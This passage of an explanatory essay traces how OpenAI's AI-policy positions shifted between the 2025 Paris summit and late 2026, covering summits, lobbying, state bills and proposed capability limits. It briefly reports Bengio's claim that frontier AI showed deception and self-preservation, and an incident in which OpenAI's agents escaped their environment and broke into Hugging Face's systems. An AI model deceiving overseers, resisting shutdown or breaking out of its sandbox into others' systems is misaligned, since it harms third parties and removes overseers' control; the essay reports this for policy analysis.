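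On the evening of 10 February, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI, had submitted a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI to its board. Altman replied on Musk's social network, X, with a mock offer to buy it for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's bid, as Democracy Now!'s *Sam Altman and Elon Musk Troll Each Other over OpenAI* (2025) reported. At Station F, he said OpenAI was "not for sale" because it had a mission to make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every area, benefit all of humanity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had earlier dismissed the bid as coming from a rival who had struggled to keep up. Altman was appealing to the mission while changing the legal structure that was meant to protect it. Malay Mail's *‘We have a mission’* (2025), which carried AFP's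 report, noted that OpenAI was raising money and turning itself into a for-profit company at the time.

### What governments asked for in private

Altman compared Paris with the earlier summits in an interview for Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. "It seems like very different energy," he said. People were excited, he added, and were now thinking that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". In his account, people still cared about safety but had become more hopeful about achieving it.

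OpenAI executives also told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. The executives had a commercial interest in this account. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a data centre project in the United States with a planned cost of $500 billion. OpenAI was also looking for government customers. At a briefing alongside the summit on 11 February, OpenAI staff presented its products as "democratic AI" that governments could use instead of "autocratic AI", according to *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’* (Hersey, 2025). Staff also said the company was advising governments on how to prepare their whole economies for AI. Leaders who met OpenAI as an adviser on their economies had good reason to talk about infrastructure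 and may have raised safety with other people.

Still, leaders' public statements fit the executives' account. Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced a plan to raise total European investment to €200 billion. Caroli noticed that when Macron described a European model for AI, he spoke of intellectual property, creativity and protecting children. He left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

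### The declaration and the refusals

The summit's final text was a short, non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories list priorities for serving the public interest and closing digital divides. They agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to work more on AI's environmental impact, and to create a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. Unlike the Bletchley chair's statement, the Paris text did not give companies a role in testing new models.

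CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories, including China. Other counts are slightly lower. Britain, which hosted the first summit, and the United States, where OpenAI and most of its main rivals are based, both refused to sign. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American delegation reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusion and the environment.

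Campaigners concerned with extreme risks were also unhappy. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft dated 30 January, in which Andrea Miotti of the group ControlAI found "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the United Nations and elsewhere.

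### The critics, and the talk of safety outside the main hall

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was the most prominent executive to object. In a statement from Anthropic, he called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's risks, and the economic disruption it would cause. He expected powerful AI to bring perhaps the largest change to the global labour market in history, and asked governments to start measuring its effects and eventually to make sure everyone shared in the gains.

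Amodei and Altman both expected rapid progress in AI, and both ran companies that stood to profit from it. Amodei's concern for democracies was also close to OpenAI's pitch for "democratic AI". But that week Amodei wanted political leaders to treat risks and job losses as urgent, while Altman mostly encouraged them, and the businesses at Station F, to move faster.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner with no AI product to sell, wrote on X that the science showed major risks soon, that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed its chance to do so. At a side event on the Sunday, he said that frontier AI had already shown a capacity for deception and self-preservation. Bengio had also coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, which had more than a hundred contributors. It came out shortly before the summit, so leaders had a recent assessment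 of the risks when they chose to emphasise growth.

Others thought safety had remained on the agenda. Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, told Axios that important discussions about safety were taking place even if the official results showed little progress. About 100 side events took place around the summit, some of them on the loss of human control over advanced models. China also announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the "existential threats" that had dominated Bletchley.

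These accounts are compatible, because the safety discussions mostly happened away from the leaders and the main stage. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the official programme accurately, and Finlay was talking about conversations around it. OpenAI likewise addressed safety in a written report and growth in Altman's public remarks. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and many had done so. According to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the summit, and they used their time on stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

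## How OpenAI's policy position changed, and why

In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, OpenAI sent the White House a list of policy requests that did not include the licensing agency Altman had proposed in 2023. By September 2026, the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. Over these years, it changed its position on whether anyone should approve a model before release, who should test it, which level of government should make the rules, and which danger governments should worry about most.

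### Voluntary tests and protection from the states

The Trump administration had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025) proposed a partnership between the federal government and AI companies, which would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials would test models, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. Participating companies would get an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models.

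Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He cited SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest models, as an example of the rules he wanted to override, though the governor had vetoed it in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that only an act of Congress could override state law.

The plan would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything. The company had agreed to government testing the previous August, so it would have gained legal protection in return for something it was already doing.

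Lehane also asked for help with data centres, for the right to train models on copyrighted material, and for export rules that would spread American AI abroad. He presented losing to China as the main danger. He argued that state laws made this more likely because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

Lehane told Axios that week that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". He thought state legislators were treating AI like social media, when it was closer to electricity. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman had "begged" for regulation many times and that his company now wanted protection from it.

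Altman took a similar position when he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe into a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman said "disastrous". He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules, and favoured a single, light-touch federal framework. Cruz had worded his question to invite that answer, and Altman had disliked the European rules in 2023 too. But a licence for powerful models is a form of prior approval, and he made no exception for such licences.

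### From New Delhi to Evian

OpenAI returned to extreme risks before the end of the year in a post on AI progress, where it called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". It also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more capable successors with little human help. It wanted the leading developers to agree on safety principles.

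At the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, Altman said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He also said the world "urgently" needed regulation and safeguards, and might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could respond quickly when circumstances changed.

He spent more of the speech on the danger that one company or country would control the technology, which he said could lead to ruin. He proposed making AI widely available and accepting that some things would go wrong. OpenAI sells that access, and he named no rule that the company should have to follow.

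Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives were working against some of the people who wrote such rules. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry, and that Lehane was considered a force behind it. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety and transparency. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode liked some of OpenAI's new ideas on auditing and incident reporting but complained that the company's leaders were attacking politicians for proposing the same things.

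By June, OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the state laws it supported. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) called for a federal law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for frontier AI safety, to evaluate the most capable models. This went well beyond the voluntary scheme of March 2025. The duty would fall on CAISI, though OpenAI would presumably have to give it access. The agenda did not specify what should happen if a model did badly. OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework existed.

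Two weeks later, Altman addressed the G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, according to excerpts OpenAI gave to the press, which AFP reported in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*. He said technologists had special knowledge of AI but no "special wisdom about humanity". He asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help countries cooperate, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

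The forum would have had no stated power over OpenAI. Altman added that US law would govern OpenAI because it is an American company. His audience had reason to care, because the Trump administration had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models.

### Mandatory rules and limits on capability

That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment the company was running them in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

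On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated research demanded "more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned. The law he described would require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into and materially accessed or damaged during development or testing. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

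These were the most specific duties OpenAI had yet asked governments to impose on it. Lehane wanted the states to keep legislating until Congress acted. He called this "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar safeguards that Congress can later adopt.

Lehane endorsed four California bills that were on their way to the governor. As he described them, only SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots used by children and teenagers, would put direct duties on chatbot developers. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and AB 1864 would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills. He wrote that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

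Lehane wanted governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for licences. Safety bars could restrict a company more than requiring a licence to release a finished model. He did not say which authority would decide whether a developer had failed to meet one.

OpenAI then made its case internationally. On 21 September it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for compatible international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Altman urged countries to cooperate at the United Nations that week.

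On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

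They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Pachocki had put forward the idea a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

If the leading developers agreed to this, OpenAI might have to stop making its models more capable until it had shown that they were safe. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying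 there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a requirement to prove safety before each step would be a serious constraint if someone enforced it. Altman and Brockman now had a way to measure the threshold that Altman had left undefined in 2023, but they did not include the agency he had proposed then.

### What changed and what stayed the same

| Date | Approval | Testing | Who makes the rules | Main danger |
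|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Licence, or perhaps registration, above a capability threshold | Developers and outside experts | A national agency, with international oversight | Very powerful future models |
| March–May 2025 | None | Federal government, if the company volunteers | Federal government, overriding the states | Losing to China or missing out on AI's benefits |
| June 2026 | None | Federal government, required by law | States until a federal law replaces them, plus an international forum | Cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and too much power in few hands |
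| September 2026 | No licence, but shared rules on when to slow or stop | Independent assessors, required by law | States until Congress acts, plus international standards | AI advancing faster than safeguards |
| November 2026 | Proof of safeguards before each capability threshold | Not specified | Agreement among developers, with society deciding the limits | Loss of human control |

OpenAI reversed its position most sharply on state AI safety laws, seeking protection from them in 2025 and endorsing several in 2026. Its long-term preference was still a single federal law. It also moved from supporting voluntary testing to supporting mandatory testing, and its main concern shifted from too little AI to too little control over it. It did not return to the proposal for a government agency that could grant and withdraw licences.

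### Did OpenAI learn from its own models?

OpenAI says it adjusts its views as it learns from releasing models, an explanation that predates the growth message of 2025. In their May 2024 reply to Jan Leike, reproduced in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Altman and Brockman wrote that "empirical understanding" could guide the way to human-level AI. In March 2025, Lehane told Axios that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying the technology. Altman said in New Delhi that gradual release had worked "surprisingly well so far".

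On this account, two quiet years made the company more relaxed, and then more capable models and a serious breach alarmed it. The September 2026 proposals fit this account well, because they came soon after the breach and their duty to notify organisations whose systems a model has entered directly addresses that kind of incident. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had just acknowledged that it did not fully know how to pursue self-improving AI safely.

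The explanation is weaker for 2025. Altman had proposed licences for models more powerful than the existing ones, so good experience with GPT-4 was no reason to drop the idea. OpenAI's tests were not especially reassuring either. In its February 2025 safety report for Deep Research, the company warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A few weeks later, Lehane described the industry as comfortable.

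The breach also came too late to explain the start of the second change. OpenAI had already called the risks potentially catastrophic in 2025 and asked for compulsory federal evaluations in early June 2026. Rising capabilities may account for those steps.

### Commercial and infrastructure interests

OpenAI had much more to gain from government in 2025 than in 2023. It now had the Stargate data centres to build and needed permits, power and export approval, which gave it good reason to present AI as a national opportunity. In a profile by Brunswick Review (2025), Lehane's advice for winning the AI race was to "think big, act big, build big". His letter to the White House divided the world into a "Total Addressable Market" of every country except China and its few allies, and a smaller market of countries that preferred to build on American AI. In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White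 House again about energy and the obstacles to building infrastructure.

These interests did not shrink in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public by June. But commercial pressure alone does not seem to explain its policy, because it asked for more rules that year, not fewer. In September it also stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and Brockman later put it. That month, Altman told Fortune in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, rather than business pressure, had to determine the company's pace.

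Regulation can serve a company's interests too. Altman and Brockman argued that shared limits would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and Lehane wrote that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. Public opinion was a problem for the industry by then. In April, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) cited a poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively. Lehane responded at the time by criticising "doomers" and asking for more explanation of AI's benefits, but five months later he was asking for mandatory rules. Commercial interest therefore explains the 2025 requests well, but it is of little use in explaining the 2026 ones because it could have led the company either to resist rules or to welcome them.

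### Following Washington and the summit hosts

Lehane opened the March 2025 letter by quoting President Trump, then quoted JD Vance's speech in Paris. He told Axios that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". The letter was a reply to the administration's own request, so some flattery was to be expected, but OpenAI and the administration also both wanted fewer restrictions, more infrastructure and victory over China.

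However, OpenAI held some of these positions before Trump took office. In August 2024, it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A month earlier, Altman had written in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). Trump's election probably made OpenAI more willing to press these arguments and leave out its requests for oversight.

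In 2026 OpenAI openly disagreed with Trump. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported Altman's appeal for global cooperation alongside Trump's rejection of a global approach. US policy was also becoming less consistent. The government had restricted Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI released its proposed international standards in September after talks between the United States and China, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026). OpenAI may have seen an opportunity in this shift, even though its proposals went further than the president wanted.

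The summit hosts seem to have influenced Altman's emphasis more than his policies. He praised French infrastructure in France and Indian democracy in India, and his request for an international forum at Evian resembled Macron's plea for cooperation the same day. But Altman had asked for licences months before Sunak told the public in 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate.

### Was the 2023 request always narrow?

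Altman's May 2023 blog post on superintelligence, written with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned against applying standards similar to those for superintelligence to "technology far below this bar", as The Decoder reported. Altman made the same distinction in the Senate, but people who thought OpenAI was asking for regulation of AI in general missed it. OpenAI's EU lobbying and much of its later opposition to broad rules are consistent with this distinction.

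But SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which is close to the kind of threshold Altman had described. In March 2025 Lehane asked for protection from state laws on frontier models, the one area where OpenAI had said it wanted strict oversight. In place of those laws, he offered only voluntary federal testing. OpenAI could still object that a state was the wrong authority, but that would not explain why it made the federal testing voluntary.

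The narrow reading fits 2026 better. Lehane again wanted strict duties for a handful of developers and none for start-ups, and Altman and Brockman again focused on systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had turned its attention back to the models it worried about in 2023, and it was now building some of them.
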